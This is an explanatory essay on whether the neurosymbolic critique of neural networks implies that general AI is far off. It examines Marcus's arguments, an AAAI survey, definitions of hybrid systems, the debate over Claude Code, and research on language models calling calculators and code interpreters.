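# Does needing symbolic components imply long timelines to general AI?

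## The argument that missing symbols put general AI far off, and the reply to it

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbol manipulation, an older technique that computes by explicit rules. Some critics hold that neural networks alone, however large, will not reach general AI (AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive tasks) and that they need symbolic components. Many people take this neurosymbolic critique to mean that general AI is far off. The reply is that symbolic components have existed for decades and laboratories could add them quickly, so even if the critics are entirely right, general AI might arrive hardly any later.

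### Networks, symbols, search and forecasts

A neural network consists of layers of simple numerical units joined by weighted connections. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by the weights on their connections, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function to the next layer. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each example to bring the output closer to the right answer. Nobody writes down the rule that the network ends up following. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models.

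In symbol manipulation, a programmer writes down the rule. An example is the puzzle in which a farmer must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only him and one of the three. If he leaves them together, the wolf will eat the goat, and the goat will eat the cabbage. A program can describe any situation in the puzzle with four variables, F, W, G and C, each set to "left bank" or "right bank". The programmer then needs only one rule to cover the danger, which is that a situation is forbidden if G differs from F while W or C equals G. The rule holds for every combination of values, including those the program has never processed.

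Search means going systematically through a space of possibilities to find one that meets a stated goal. Here the program starts with everything on the left bank, lists the permitted crossings, and does the same for each resulting situation until it finds one with all four on the right. The rule excludes 6 of the 16 combinations, so the search ends almost at once, and the shortest solution takes seven crossings. Most spaces are far larger. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* gives the number of positions in Go as about 10<sup>170</sup>. No computer can go through them all, so Go programs need some way of guessing which moves are worth examining.

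A formal verifier has the more limited job of checking mechanically whether a finished answer meets an exact statement of what is required. The answer can come from any source, such as a person, a language model or a lucky guess. For the puzzle, the verifier would read a list of crossings, apply the rule after each one, and accept or reject the list. Proof checkers in mathematics work the same way, but they apply the rules of logic instead of the rule about the goat.

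Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist whose critique is examined here, uses river-crossing puzzles as evidence. In *Not on the Best Path*, an interview with Leah Hoffmann, he describes generative AI systems whose solutions resemble the right answer but contain absurd steps or elements that were not in the question. A twenty-line search program would not make these mistakes, and a verifier would catch them. Some people might conclude that language models lack something important, and others that the missing part is easy to add. But the program works only because a person first read the story and chose the four variables. This step, which the program does not do, is called formalisation: translating a problem from ordinary language into a form that a solver or verifier can read.

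A timeline forecast gives the probability that general AI, under some definition, will exist by a given date. A hypothetical forecast might put the chance at 20 percent by 2035 and 50 percent by 2050. Calling general AI "far off" means placing most of the probability in distant years. A claim about what general AI requires supports a forecast only when combined with a claim about how long that requirement will take to meet.

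### What Marcus says is missing

Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, builds his case on a small experiment that he first published in 1998. He trained a multilayer perceptron, a basic type of neural network, to copy binary numbers, so that given 0010 it should return 0010. All the training numbers were even, which in binary means that they ended in 0. The network copied new even numbers correctly, but given 1111 it typically returned 1110, and given 0011 it returned 0010.

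The network failed because of how training adjusts its weights. The training algorithm changes each weight leading out of an input unit in proportion to the number on that unit. The last digit was 0 in every example, so the weights leading out of the last input unit stayed at their random starting values. The last output unit had a target of 0 every time, so it learned to give 0 regardless of the input. The training procedure had no way to apply what the network had learned about the other three digits to the fourth. A human who sees four examples forms the rule f(x) = x and applies it to any x. Marcus describes the network as interpolating well among the cases it has seen but extrapolating badly beyond them.

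Marcus argues that the network lacks the human's ability to manipulate symbols, which he breaks down into four elements: variables, such as x; instances, such as the number 1111; bindings, which temporarily tie a variable to an instance; and operations over variables, such as addition or comparison. A programmer who defines y = x + 2 defines it for all numbers at once, without relying on experience. Marcus points out that practically all the world's software, including the software that runs neural networks, depends on these four elements.

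The same machinery supports two further capacities. One is structured representation, in which symbols combine into trees and other nested forms, like folders within folders or clauses within sentences. The other is the ability to distinguish an individual from the kind it belongs to and to keep a record of that individual as it changes, much as a database does. Marcus illustrates this with tests of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Given a text in which someone had dropped clothes off at the dry cleaner's and not yet picked them up, the model said the clothes were "at my mom's house". Given six frogs on a log, of which two left while three joined, it put the total at seventeen. Both answers were of the right kind, a place and a number, but the model had lost track of the particular clothes and frogs.

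GPT-2 is long out of date, and its mistakes prove nothing about its successors. The copying experiment shows that a system can get excellent results on familiar cases and still miss the rule altogether, but it does not show that every neural network has this defect. A network built with shared weights, so that it treats all digit positions alike, would extend the copying to the last digit without any explicit variables. Marcus allows that designers can patch this particular problem in any number of ways, and that success depends heavily on how they encode the input. But he claims that such patches do not amount to a general solution, and that symbolic operations over variables are the only known way to handle abstract knowledge reliably.

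He does not want to go back to purely symbolic AI, because operations over variables don't explain learning. He argues instead for hybrids that combine learning from the neural side with abstraction from the symbolic side. But he writes that hybrids, though they may be necessary for robust intelligence, are "surely not sufficient". He also calls for large-scale knowledge, much of it abstract and causal, as well as reasoning and cognitive models. The claim he ranks as most central to the paper is that systems must build detailed internal models of the world and reason over them, much as a video game keeps track of each character's location, health and possessions.

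The computer scientist Richard Sutton doubts the argument's first premise, that general AI needs symbolic components. In a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that for seventy years general methods given more computation have beaten systems into which people built their own knowledge. He told Scientific American that adding a more manually crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake". Marcus answers that Sutton's examples come from closed domains such as games and speech recognition, whereas common sense is open-ended. If Sutton is right, the timeline to general AI doesn't depend on how long symbolic components take to add.

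The position of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), is harder to classify. He has called neurosymbolic approaches incompatible with the way neural networks learn. But in an essay for the magazine *Noema*, he and the philosopher Jacob Browning accepted that human-like AI needs symbol manipulation and argued that a network could learn it from data. Marcus, in *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, took this as a historic concession. He replied that a system that learns to manipulate symbols is still a hybrid, because how it acquired the capacity is a separate question from how the capacity works. The concession also makes it harder to derive a date from the critique. If a network can learn symbol manipulation in training, the need for symbols is no obstacle to scaling up networks, and even on Marcus's view nobody can rule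 out in advance that some future network will learn it.

### What AI researchers told their professional society

The critique had wide support as of early 2025. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) published a report on the future of the field by a panel of 24 researchers, along with a survey of its community. Of the 475 respondents, about 20 percent were students. Sixty-seven percent gave academia as their main affiliation and 19 percent gave corporate research. Fifty-three percent were in North America, 20 percent in Asia and 19 percent in Europe.

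The first of two results that bear on the critique concerns scaling, which means making existing kinds of system larger. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76 percent of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce general AI. The finding covers current AI approaches in general, although the headline mentions only language models. It also doesn't show what else might be needed, because a respondent who thinks the missing ingredient is a robot body or better memory would give the same answer as one who thinks it is symbols.

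The second result does concern symbols. AAAI asked for the "minimal percentage of symbolic AI techniques required for reaching human-level reasoning", as the report's summary words it.

| Minimal share of symbolic techniques | Respondents |
|---|---|
| 25 percent or below | 38.2 percent |
| At least 50 percent | 61.8 percent |
| of these, 75 percent or more | 24.8 percent |

The first two rows add up to 100, so nobody answered between 25 and 50 percent. This suggests that respondents picked from a short list of values. By subtraction, 37 percent of them chose a value of at least 50 percent but below 75 percent.

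The 61.8 percent is a share of those who answered the question, not of all 475 respondents. Only slightly more than 55 percent of the respondents, or a little over 260 people, chose to answer the questions on reasoning. If all of them answered this one, about 160 put the minimum at half or more. Those who chose to answer the reasoning questions were also a self-selected group. Of them, 79 percent said that reasoning was relevant to their own research, and reasoning is the part of AI with the strongest symbolic tradition. AAAI warns of this bias in its chapter on robots and other embodied systems, where 31 percent answered, and the warning applies here too.

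It is also unclear what a respondent means by "50 percent". Techniques have no common unit, and half of a system could mean half of its code, half of its computing time or half of the research effort behind it. A language model that passes each hard step to a solver might count as almost wholly neural or mostly symbolic, depending on the measure. The same respondents defined reasoning loosely. Only 23.7 percent said that a process must use a formal system and solver to count as reasoning, and 37.4 percent said that it must guarantee correctness. Perhaps more telling, 76.9 percent rated the integration of learning and reasoning as very important (6 or 7 on a scale of 7), which shows support for some kind of hybrid but not for a particular design.

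Scientific American combined the two results, reporting that most AAAI members thought neural networks alone would not match human intelligence and that a heavy dose of symbolic AI would be needed. However, the question about symbols concerned human-level reasoning, which is one part of general AI. Neither result includes a date. A researcher could consistently tell AAAI that scaling will fail and that half the techniques must be symbolic, and still expect general AI within ten years.

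### How the critique turns into a late date

The long-timeline inference is the step from the critique to the conclusion that general AI is far off. Written out, it runs as follows.

1. Neural networks alone, however large, will not reach general AI.
2. What they lack is symbol manipulation, so general AI needs symbolic components.
3. The leading AI systems do not have these components.
4. Supplying the components will take a long time.
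5. Therefore general AI is far off.

The fourth step usually goes unstated, but the conclusion depends on it. If "a long time" is changed to "about a year", the fifth step no longer follows, even though the first three are unaffected. Evidence for the critique, such as the copying experiment or the AAAI survey, supports the first two steps, and it would be the same whether the components took six months or sixty years to supply.

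The inference appears more often in online arguments about AI than in research papers. People online tend to mix it with a more pessimistic claim, that neural networks would fall short even with symbolic components attached. Someone who believes this does not need step 4, because they think adding symbolic components would not work, however quickly it was done. This is a separate argument, and the failures of networks without symbols are not evidence for it.

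Marcus asserts the first two steps outright and the third with a qualification. In the *Noema* essay, he sorts systems into those with symbol manipulation built in, those able to acquire it, and those unable to, and he writes that current deep learning systems appear to belong to the last group. He commits to much less on the fourth step. He says that the basis on which a system could learn symbolic abstractions may not have been discovered yet, and that "the whole game is to discover the right way of building hybrids". Both remarks imply that research remains to be done, but he doesn't say in them how much, and he gives no date for general AI in the essay.

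When Marcus and Hoffmann discussed when someone might come up with a better idea, Marcus said, "It could come tomorrow or it might take a decade or more." That is very nearly a refusal to infer a long timeline. His 2020 paper is about "robust" AI, which people can rely on across a wide range of problems and which he describes as less ambitious than general AI. The only forecast in its discussion of hybrids is that within a few years many people would wonder why deep learning researchers had tried for so long to do without symbols. These texts support citing Marcus for the view that general AI needs symbolic components, but not for the view that this need puts general AI decades away.

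Someone could defend step 4 by pointing to history. Marcus reports that the hybrids of the 1990s never gained much traction. He also reports that Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to write down common-sense knowledge in logical form, took thousands of person-years, and that most people who know it regard it as a failure. But as he explains, such a record is a poor guide. A technique can fail for decades because something else it needs is missing. The early hybrids may have suffered from the weak neural networks of their day. Deep learning itself seemed to have failed in the early 2000s, shortly before it began to succeed, thanks more to new hardware and larger data sets than to fundamentally new algorithms.

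The difficulty of the work is a better reason to think general AI is far off. In the Scientific American article, Nicola Jones calls combining the two kinds of AI into an all-purpose system a formidable challenge, and the computer scientist William Regli compares it to designing a "two-headed beast". Both are close to the subject, but neither estimates how many years it would take.

Another reason given for expecting a long delay is neglect. Marcus says that far fewer resources have gone into hybrids than into pure deep learning, and he complains to Hoffmann that venture capitalists want to invest only in language models, leaving nothing for other approaches. Supporters of the long-timeline inference should be wary of this reason. If hybrids are behind because few people have worked on them, the delay will last only as long as the neglect does, and laboratories with large budgets could end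 it soon after they became convinced that scaling had stopped working. Slow progress with little funding is weak evidence of how fast the work would go with more. The case for step 4 therefore has to rest mainly on the difficulty of the problem, which would remain after the money arrived.

### The reply in four premises

Defenders of the short-delay argument dispute only step 4. They accept, at least for the sake of argument, that neural networks alone will not reach general AI and that symbolic components are necessary, but they argue from four premises that needing them adds little delay.

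1. The symbolic parts exist. This premise is false if what general AI needs is a kind of symbolic machinery that nobody has built, such as a system that forms its own variables and rules from experience.
2. They can be connected to neural networks quickly. This premise is false if getting the two sides to work as one general system takes many years of research, however mature each side is on its own.
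3. Once connected, they supply what was missing. This premise is false if the combined system goes on failing where the network failed, for instance because it cannot formalise everyday problems or because it lacks the concepts that a solver would need to work on.
4. The work does not hold up the rest. This premise is false if other necessary research has to wait for the symbolic part, or if adding that part forces laboratories to redo much of what they have already done.

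The first premise has the most concrete support. AAAI traces automated reasoning back to the Logic Theorist, a 1950s program, and lists the tools the field has produced since. They include SAT solvers, which determine whether any assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true, and SMT solvers, which extend the method to formulas with arithmetic and other structures. Few things in AI are as mature as these tools, which engineers use to verify computer chips and software.

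What counts as "quickly" in the second premise depends on the forecast under discussion. A two-year delay matters much more to someone who expects general AI in five years than to someone who expects it in forty. The fourth premise is about the order of the work. Suppose the symbolic part takes D years and everything else general AI requires takes R years. If the two proceed side by side, general AI arrives after whichever is longer, so the symbolic part causes no delay as long as D is no greater than R. If the rest can start only when the symbolic part is done, general AI arrives after R + D years, a delay of D years. With the fourth premise, the conclusion can therefore hold even if the symbolic work is slow, provided the remaining work takes at least as long.

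The short-delay argument would remove only one reason for expecting general AI late. Someone can accept all four premises and still expect it late in the century because of limits on computing power or some other missing capacity unrelated to symbols. Refuting a premise would not by itself establish step 4 either. If the symbolic parts took three years to connect instead of the one their advocates had promised, the second premise would be in doubt, but that delay would not put general AI far off.

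"Symbolic parts" has to mean the same thing in all four premises. The phrase can mean existing software that a network calls on or that checks its output, or it can mean variables, rules and structured models that the system forms for itself and uses in learning and reasoning. The solvers on AAAI's list are symbolic parts in the first sense. Marcus is asking for something closer to the second when he calls for systems that "routinely acquire, represent, and manipulate abstract knowledge". An argument that relied on the solvers for its first premise and on Marcus's kind of system for its third would be using the phrase in two different senses.

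## What counts as a hybrid of neural and symbolic AI

People use the word "hybrid" both for a chatbot with a calculator attached and for a machine that works out its own concepts and rules from experience. AI companies already sell the first kind, but the second exists at most in narrow forms. If general AI needs symbolic components, whether those components already exist depends on which kind of hybrid it needs.

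### A weak sense and a strong sense

A hybrid in the weak sense combines a trained network with separate symbolic software. The network may call the software, or the software may run the network or check its output. Examples are a chatbot that sends a sum to a calculator and a search program that uses a network to pick out promising moves.

Taken literally, the definition makes every neural network a hybrid, because ordinary software runs them all, if only to multiply the weights and print the output. In the view of d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, a network isn't neurosymbolic just because it is written in a programming language, or because it is a language model that takes in and puts out words, which are symbols. He does count a language model that writes a program for a computer to run, because symbol manipulation then contributes to the result. So the weak sense must also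 require the symbolic software to do part of the task itself, which a calculator does but a login page doesn't.

A strong hybrid is a system whose own learning and reasoning use explicit variables, rules and structured models that it can form itself. A rule is explicit if the system can apply it to any value of its variables, combine it with other rules and revise it. The river-crossing program had an explicit rule about the goat, but a person chose the variables and wrote the rule. A strong hybrid would have to work out the variables from the story on its own.

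d'Avila Garcez describes how a system close to this might work. It trains a network for a while, extracts a symbolic description of what the network has learned, reasons formally with the description, puts the results back into the network and resumes training. His example is the relation "greater than". From pictures of towers of blocks, a network can learn which tower is taller. Pictures of handwritten digits are harder, since nothing in the shape of a 7 shows that it is greater than a 3. Yet the same rule holds in both cases: whatever exceeds the larger of two things must also exceed the smaller. A system that had extracted this rule from the towers could reuse it for the digits, and for any number of objects.

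D'Avila Garcez calls extracting knowledge from a network the main bottleneck, and thinks it may be impossible for networks as large as today's language models. He suggests extracting knowledge from small parts of a network while it is still training, and measuring how closely each extracted description matches the network's behaviour.

### Kautz's six types

Henry Kautz, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, sorted the ways of combining neural and symbolic systems into six types in *The Third AI Summer* (2022). Some of the examples below are not his, including ChatGPT's link to Wolfram Alpha (a program that computes answers from formulas and stored facts), which is newer than his article.

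| Type | How the parts fit together | Example | Sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A network turns words into numbers, processes them and turns the result back into words | A language model translating a sentence | Neither |
| 2 | A symbolic program uses a network as a subroutine | AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program | Weak |
| 3 | A network turns raw data into symbols, and a symbolic program reasons with them | The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, which answers questions about pictures | Weak |
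| 4 | Symbolic software produces the examples that a network learns from | A network trained on integrals that algebra software generated | Neither, once training ends |
| 5 | People build rules into a network's structure or training | Logic Tensor Networks, which learn to satisfy logical formulas | Between the two |
| 6 | A network calls on a symbolic reasoner when it needs one | ChatGPT sending a question to Wolfram Alpha | Weak, as built so far |

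Kautz's types describe how the parts of a system connect, but the strong sense also depends on where the symbols come from, so a type's number doesn't measure how close a system is to the strong sense. ChatGPT with Wolfram Alpha belongs to type 6, but Wolfram's engineers wrote the rules, and using them doesn't change how the network learns. Logic Tensor Networks come closer to the strong sense because their training uses the rules, although people still supply them.

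Kautz thinks the weak sense is enough. In *Tools Are All You Need*, he argues that a language model with reasoning tools is sufficient for "true artificial intelligence" (in the workshop volume *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI*, edited by Nerode and Liu, 2024). By this he means fast intuitive thinking, slow deliberate thinking and consciousness, which is a different standard from matching humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. His University of Virginia research page, *Neurosymbolic Reasoning*, describes the subject as giving language models the ability to use formal reasoning tools.

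He tried the idea on GPT-4 with a puzzle about three houses in a row, their owners and their pets. One clue was that the dog's house is not next to the cat's. Working alone, GPT-4 found an arrangement that satisfied every clue, discarded it and chose one with the dog next door to the cat. Kautz then described in the prompt how to send a logical formula to a SAT solver, and wrote a very small program to pass the messages. GPT-4 translated the clues into a formula and the solver returned a correct arrangement. (The clues also allow a second one, with two of the owners swapped, but a SAT solver can stop at the first solution it finds.)

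The next puzzle, about four ambassadors, omitted the condition that each had a different field of expertise, and GPT-4 left it out of its formula. GPT-4 succeeded after Kautz added a paragraph explaining the unstated assumptions in such puzzles. Kautz had connected two existing programs with little effort, but he had also supplied some of the understanding himself. He acknowledges that researchers still have to develop prompts for many other kinds of problem and work out how a model can bring in relevant background knowledge.

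### Four cases near the border

A language model that calls a calculator is a hybrid only in the weak sense. The calculator's rules work for every number within its range, including numbers absent from the model's training data. Marcus's digit-copying network lacked this ability, and the language model hasn't gained it by calling a calculator. It has learned when to send a sum and how to write it down, and if it sends the wrong sum, the calculator will compute that sum without correcting the mistake.

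Chess engines reverse the roles. Stockfish, which Scientific American calls the best chess program today, pairs a neural network with a symbolic tree of allowable moves. The network evaluates positions, and the search program uses the evaluations to choose a move. Stockfish is also a hybrid in the weak sense, and coupling its parts more closely would not change that. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaGo as tightly integrated, because its network steers the growth of the search tree instead of calling an outside tool. The paper also notes that the rules of Go stay fixed and all the learning happens in the network. It places AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves mathematical statements, further along. AlphaProof proposes its own intermediate statements, which become part of the symbolic problem and can help with other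 problems.

A model that reasons step by step in plain text is not a hybrid in the weak sense, because no separate software takes part. It looks as if it is manipulating symbols, but the network predicts these steps in the same way as any other text, and nothing ensures that each line follows from the one before. Chiatti and colleagues put such reasoning at the implicit end of their scale. d'Avila Garcez calls it trial and error, and cites a 2024 study in which changing only the names in a problem could greatly affect a model's performance. Those tests are too old to show how accurate current models are, but even a model that got every step right would not be a hybrid in this sense. The model would become a hybrid if a program checked its steps, or collected many attempts and picked the most common answer.

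The hardest case is a network that learns to follow rules internally. Suppose the digit-copying network had learned a mechanism that copies any digit in any position. It wouldn't be a hybrid in the weak sense, because it has no separate software. It could still come closer to the strong sense if the mechanism worked like a variable and the network could form others like it. Marcus's reply to LeCun and Browning implies that he would accept this as a hybrid. A network that had learned many special cases might get the same test scores, so researchers have to look for symbol-like mechanisms inside the network. If they found them, the laboratory would have met the strong requirement without adding a symbolic component.

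### The dispute over Claude Code

Claude Code is a program from Anthropic that writes and edits software. It sends the user's request to Claude, Anthropic's language model, which replies with text or an instruction, such as to open a file or run a test. Ordinary code carries out the instruction, returns the result to the model and repeats this until the task is finished. Programmers call this code a scaffold or harness.

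In 2026, after Claude Code's source code leaked, Marcus argued in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that the program was neurosymbolic and that this, rather than scaling, made it better. His main evidence is print.ts, a component he describes as a 3,167-line kernel that matches patterns. Much of it is a large set of if-then rules, with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting, inside a loop that follows fixed rules. Neural networks are supposed to excel at pattern matching, so Marcus infers that Anthropic used rules because it could not trust a network to get the patterns right.

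These figures show that Claude Code contains a lot of rule-based code. It also runs code that the model writes, so it is clearly a hybrid in the weak sense. But the figures don't show why it works well. A branch point is a place where a program chooses between courses of action, and a large payroll system might have hundreds. To separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's, someone would have to test the same model with and without the scaffold, and the same scaffold with older and newer models. Marcus's post reports no such comparison. Language models often do better with tools and scaffolds, but that doesn't show how much of Claude Code's improvement came from better models.

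Many commenters on the post, several of them programmers, rejected the label. Some said that the scaffold only organises calls to the model, and that the model is what solves the task. One argued that if a few rules around a model were enough, then checking usernames and passwords would make ChatGPT neurosymbolic. Password checks don't meet the condition that the software must work on the task itself, but running a test and sending the errors back to the model does, as does much of the software in today's AI products. So the critics are right that the label, used this way, no longer identifies a distinctive approach.

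Another reader recalled that simple text-matching software already checked GPT-3's output for harmful content. If rule-based code has surrounded language models almost from the start, its presence alone can't explain why Claude Code is better than earlier products. Readers also objected that a function of more than 3,000 lines is poor engineering. Marcus agrees, and in a footnote calls the symbolic part "a mess".

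Specialists don't agree on the boundary either. Chiatti and colleagues, who include d'Avila Garcez, count any computer program that a language model uses for reasoning as a symbolic component. They also describe commercial software as "implicitly neurosymbolic" when ordinary code connects its neural components. Marcus (2025), in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, quotes the machine-learning researcher François Chollet as saying that a language model with a code interpreter (software that runs programs) is obviously neurosymbolic and that this definition is universally accepted.

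Belle and Marcus (2026) are more cautious. In a footnote to *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, they leave open whether adding a Python interpreter counts as neurosymbolic in the same way as adding a SAT solver. A SAT solver finds the answer by itself, so the network only has to state the problem. A Python interpreter carries out the instructions it receives, so the network must also supply the method, and a mistaken method will produce a mistaken answer. Both tools work by explicit rules over variables and meet the weak definition, but the interpreter leaves more of the reasoning to the network, which is the unreliable part according to the critique.

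Marcus calls Claude Code a "massive vindication". The claim is partly convincing as a reply to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. According to Marcus's 2025 essay, Hinton in 2018 compared hybrids to sticking electricity onto a petrol engine instead of building an electric car, and said that recent progress had come from data, "not from people putting programs inside". Companies have since put programs inside their AI systems. But this is much weaker evidence that networks alone can't reach general AI, because a company may use ordinary code that is cheap and predictable even where a network could do the same job.

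### Each argument works in only one sense

If general AI needs symbolic components only in the weak sense, the requirement has largely been met. According to Chiatti and colleagues, industry has spent the last decade developing products that combine neural components with rule-based code, largely independently of academic neurosymbolic research. They add that a lack of formal neurosymbolic methods hasn't stopped companies from deploying these products. The long-timeline inference then fails at its third step, the claim that the leading systems lack symbolic components. General AI could still be far off for other reasons.

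If general AI needs a hybrid in the strong sense, the third step may well be true. d'Avila Garcez wrote in December 2025 that the leaders of the AI industry had not adopted neurosymbolic AI as a mainstream approach, whereas Marcus announced in 2026 that Anthropic had gone exactly where he wanted the field to go. The two claims are compatible, because d'Avila Garcez is asking for something much closer to the strong sense. But the short-delay argument then loses its best evidence, which is that SAT solvers and programming languages are decades old. People supply the variables and rules for those tools, so their age doesn't show how long it would take to build a system that forms its own. The length of the delay is therefore unknown, but this doesn't show that it would be long.

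### Whether a middle sense escapes

Chiatti and colleagues place systems on four scales rather than simply classing them as neurosymbolic or not. The scales cover how explicit a system's reasoning is, what it can guarantee, how well people can read and change its representations, and how far knowledge guides its learning. A system can be at one end of one scale and in the middle of another. They admit that the scales are only qualitative so far. Still, many designs are possible between a chatbot with a calculator and a machine that forms all its own concepts, and general AI might need one of them.

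A hybrid can couple its neural and symbolic parts more closely. *Current Practices for Building LLM-Powered Reasoning Tools Are Ad Hoc* (2025) criticises tools that run language models and symbolic algorithms one after the other, so that each piece of data is either neural or symbolic at any given moment. It proposes a computational model, Neurosymbolic Transition Systems, that would remove this strict boundary. Closely coupled systems already exist, such as DeepProbLog (2018), in which a logic program uses a network's outputs as uncertain facts and the logic influences the network's training.

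Closely coupled systems such as DeepProbLog give laboratories a starting point, but they don't show that the remaining work would be quick. Belle and Marcus report that the field has no unified framework, that a network trained to respect a rule may still break it, and that networks can learn properties other than the intended ones. DeepProbLog is eight years old, and today's leading products are not built on anything like it. That may be because the approach is technically difficult or because large laboratories haven't been interested. Either way, evidence about speed has to come from attempts to scale up closely coupled systems, not from the long history of SAT solvers.

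A more promising answer is a language model that writes its own programs. Suppose Claude Code writes a function that converts dates from one format to another, tests it, saves it and reuses it the next day. The system itself wrote the function, which has explicit variables and applies to any date. Chiatti and colleagues see a close resemblance between neurosymbolic learning and agents that generate a function from a few examples, test it and refine it. In this case the short-delay argument can appeal to old software after all, because the interpreter supplies the symbolic machinery and the language model writes new rules for it to run.

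The date converter falls short of the strong sense for two reasons. First, the function sits in a file outside the network, so the network's later learning need not draw on it, and the network still has to recognise when the function applies. Second, the rule for converting dates is easy to write down, unlike rules for concepts such as "fragile" or "owes a favour". The fact that Python is decades old doesn't show whether models can form and reuse explicit versions of such concepts. If they can, a hybrid in the middle sense could meet the critique with little new symbolic software. Otherwise, models will have useful libraries of code but still lack the abstractions they would need elsewhere.

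### Marcus's reply that the hybrid is only a start

Marcus accepts that companies have begun to build hybrids, but in the post about Claude Code he calls neurosymbolic AI "just the *starting point*" and says that only the first part of his four-part programme has happened. In the 2025 essay, he says that adding code interpreters to language models has value, but he isn't convinced that it leads to general AI. He wants much closer integration and suspects that leaving language models at the core may be a mistake.

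This is consistent with what Marcus wrote in 2020, that hybrids would not be sufficient, but it means that predicting a late date for general AI now needs a different argument. Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), a summary of an interview on stage, reports that he thinks AI companies have quietly adopted symbolic methods. It then lists breakthroughs he believes general AI still needs, including better internal models of the world, reasoning about time and space, and the ability to derive structured representations from raw data. He expects these problems to take at least a decade to solve, which is a firmer forecast than his remark to Hoffmann that a better idea could come tomorrow.

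Deriving structured representations from raw data is close to the strong sense of a hybrid, so Marcus's forecast supplies the time estimate missing from the fourth step of the long-timeline inference. But the estimate is for solving research problems, and adding a solver or an interpreter would not shorten it much. Someone who cites Marcus to support a late date therefore has to show why those problems should take ten years or more, and can't rely on the claim that AI companies have yet to discover symbolic methods.

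## Connecting language models to code interpreters and other tools

The most general way to attach symbolic software to a neural network is to let a language model write programs and have a computer run them. An interpreter for a language such as Python can add two numbers or plan a delivery route, so a laboratory that connects one gains thousands of symbolic tools at once. This is the most favourable case for the first two premises of the short-delay argument, because interpreters already exist and laboratories have connected them quickly over the past few years.

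### How a tool call works

A language model can only produce text. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), which announced the first tools for ChatGPT, explains that this text can contain useful instructions but that another process has to carry them out. The scaffold is that process. Suppose a factory has 48,763 boxes of 276 screws each, and a user asks how many 5,000-screw crates it needs to repack all the screws.

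1. The scaffold gives the model the user's question together with a description of the available tools, all as text.
2. The model writes a request in a fixed format, which names the tool and contains the input for it. Here the input is a short Python program.
3. The scaffold detects the request, pauses the model and passes the program to the interpreter.
4. The interpreter runs the program and returns the output, 2692.
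5. The scaffold adds this output to the conversation as text, and the model continues writing from there.

The program might look like this:

```
import math
screws = 48763 * 276
crates = math.ceil(screws / 5000)
print(crates)
```

The interpreter multiplies the first two numbers to get 13,458,588, divides by 5,000 to get 2,691.7176, and rounds up because the remaining screws need a crate too. Without the tool, the model would have to predict the product's digits one after another, as it predicts any other text.

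If the model had rounded down instead of up, the interpreter would have returned 2,691, and 3,588 screws would have been left without a crate. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the interpreter doesn't catch such mistakes in translating a problem into code.

### From a calculator to models that choose their own tools

In May 2022, AI21 Labs connected a calculator to its own language model. *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend et al., 2022) describes a set of neural and symbolic modules and a router, a small neural network that sends each question to the most suitable module. To use the calculator, the router has to extract an operation and its numbers from ordinary language. This takes some knowledge of the world, since "I lost one ball" and "I dropped one ball" call for the same subtraction.

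The team generated questions from templates and trained the system on them. After training on one-digit additions alone, the system scored 100 percent on additions of up to nine digits. GPT-3, without a calculator, scored 80 percent on three-digit additions and 9 percent on five-digit ones. But when the team trained the system on numbers written as digits and tested it on numbers written as words, accuracy fell to 15.6 percent. Karpas and colleagues note that every error came from passing the calculator the wrong numbers or the wrong operation. Training on numbers written as words raised accuracy on such questions to 98.8 percent.

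Six months later, a group at Carnegie Mellon University replaced the calculator with a full Python interpreter and did without the extra training. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) gave the model a prompt containing a few word problems, each with a program that solves it, followed by a new problem. They say such prompts are generally "easy and quick" to write. Their main model was Codex, which OpenAI had trained on computer code. On GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, Codex solved 65.6 percent when it reasoned in plain text and 72.0 percent when it wrote programs. When the researchers replaced one number in each problem with a random number of up to seven digits, Codex solved only 23.1 percent in plain text but still solved 61.2 percent with programs.

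To test whether the improvement came from writing the reasoning as code or from running the code, Gao and colleagues had Codex write a program and then predict its output without an interpreter. Codex solved only 23.2 percent of the GSM8K problems this way. So in 2022 even a network that wrote good programs could not reliably predict their output, which is the kind of weakness that the neurosymbolic critique describes.

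The prompts in these experiments directed the model to write Python for every problem. In February 2023, researchers at Meta and Universitat Pompeu Fabra trained a model to choose when to use a tool. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, had GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters (adjustable weights), insert possible tool calls into ordinary web text. In a sentence reporting that 400 of 1,400 participants had passed a test, for example, the model might insert a request to divide 400 by 1,400 just before the percentage. The researchers ran each call and kept it only if

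L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

L measures how badly the model predicts the words that follow. L⁺ is its value when the model has both the call and the result. L⁻ is the lower of its values with no call and with a call but no result. τ is a threshold the researchers set. A call therefore stayed in the text only if its result made the next words sufficiently easier to predict. The researchers then trained the model on the text containing these calls, and it learned to make similar calls itself.

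Schick and colleagues tested the finished model with and without its tools. On three collections of math word problems, the model scored at least twice as high with the calculator.

| Problem collection | GPT-J before training | Trained, calls off | Trained, calls on | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDiv | 7.5 percent | 14.8 percent | 40.4 percent | 14.0 percent |
| SVAMP | 5.2 percent | 6.3 percent | 29.4 percent | 10.0 percent |
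| MAWPS | 9.9 percent | 15.0 percent | 44.0 percent | 19.8 percent |

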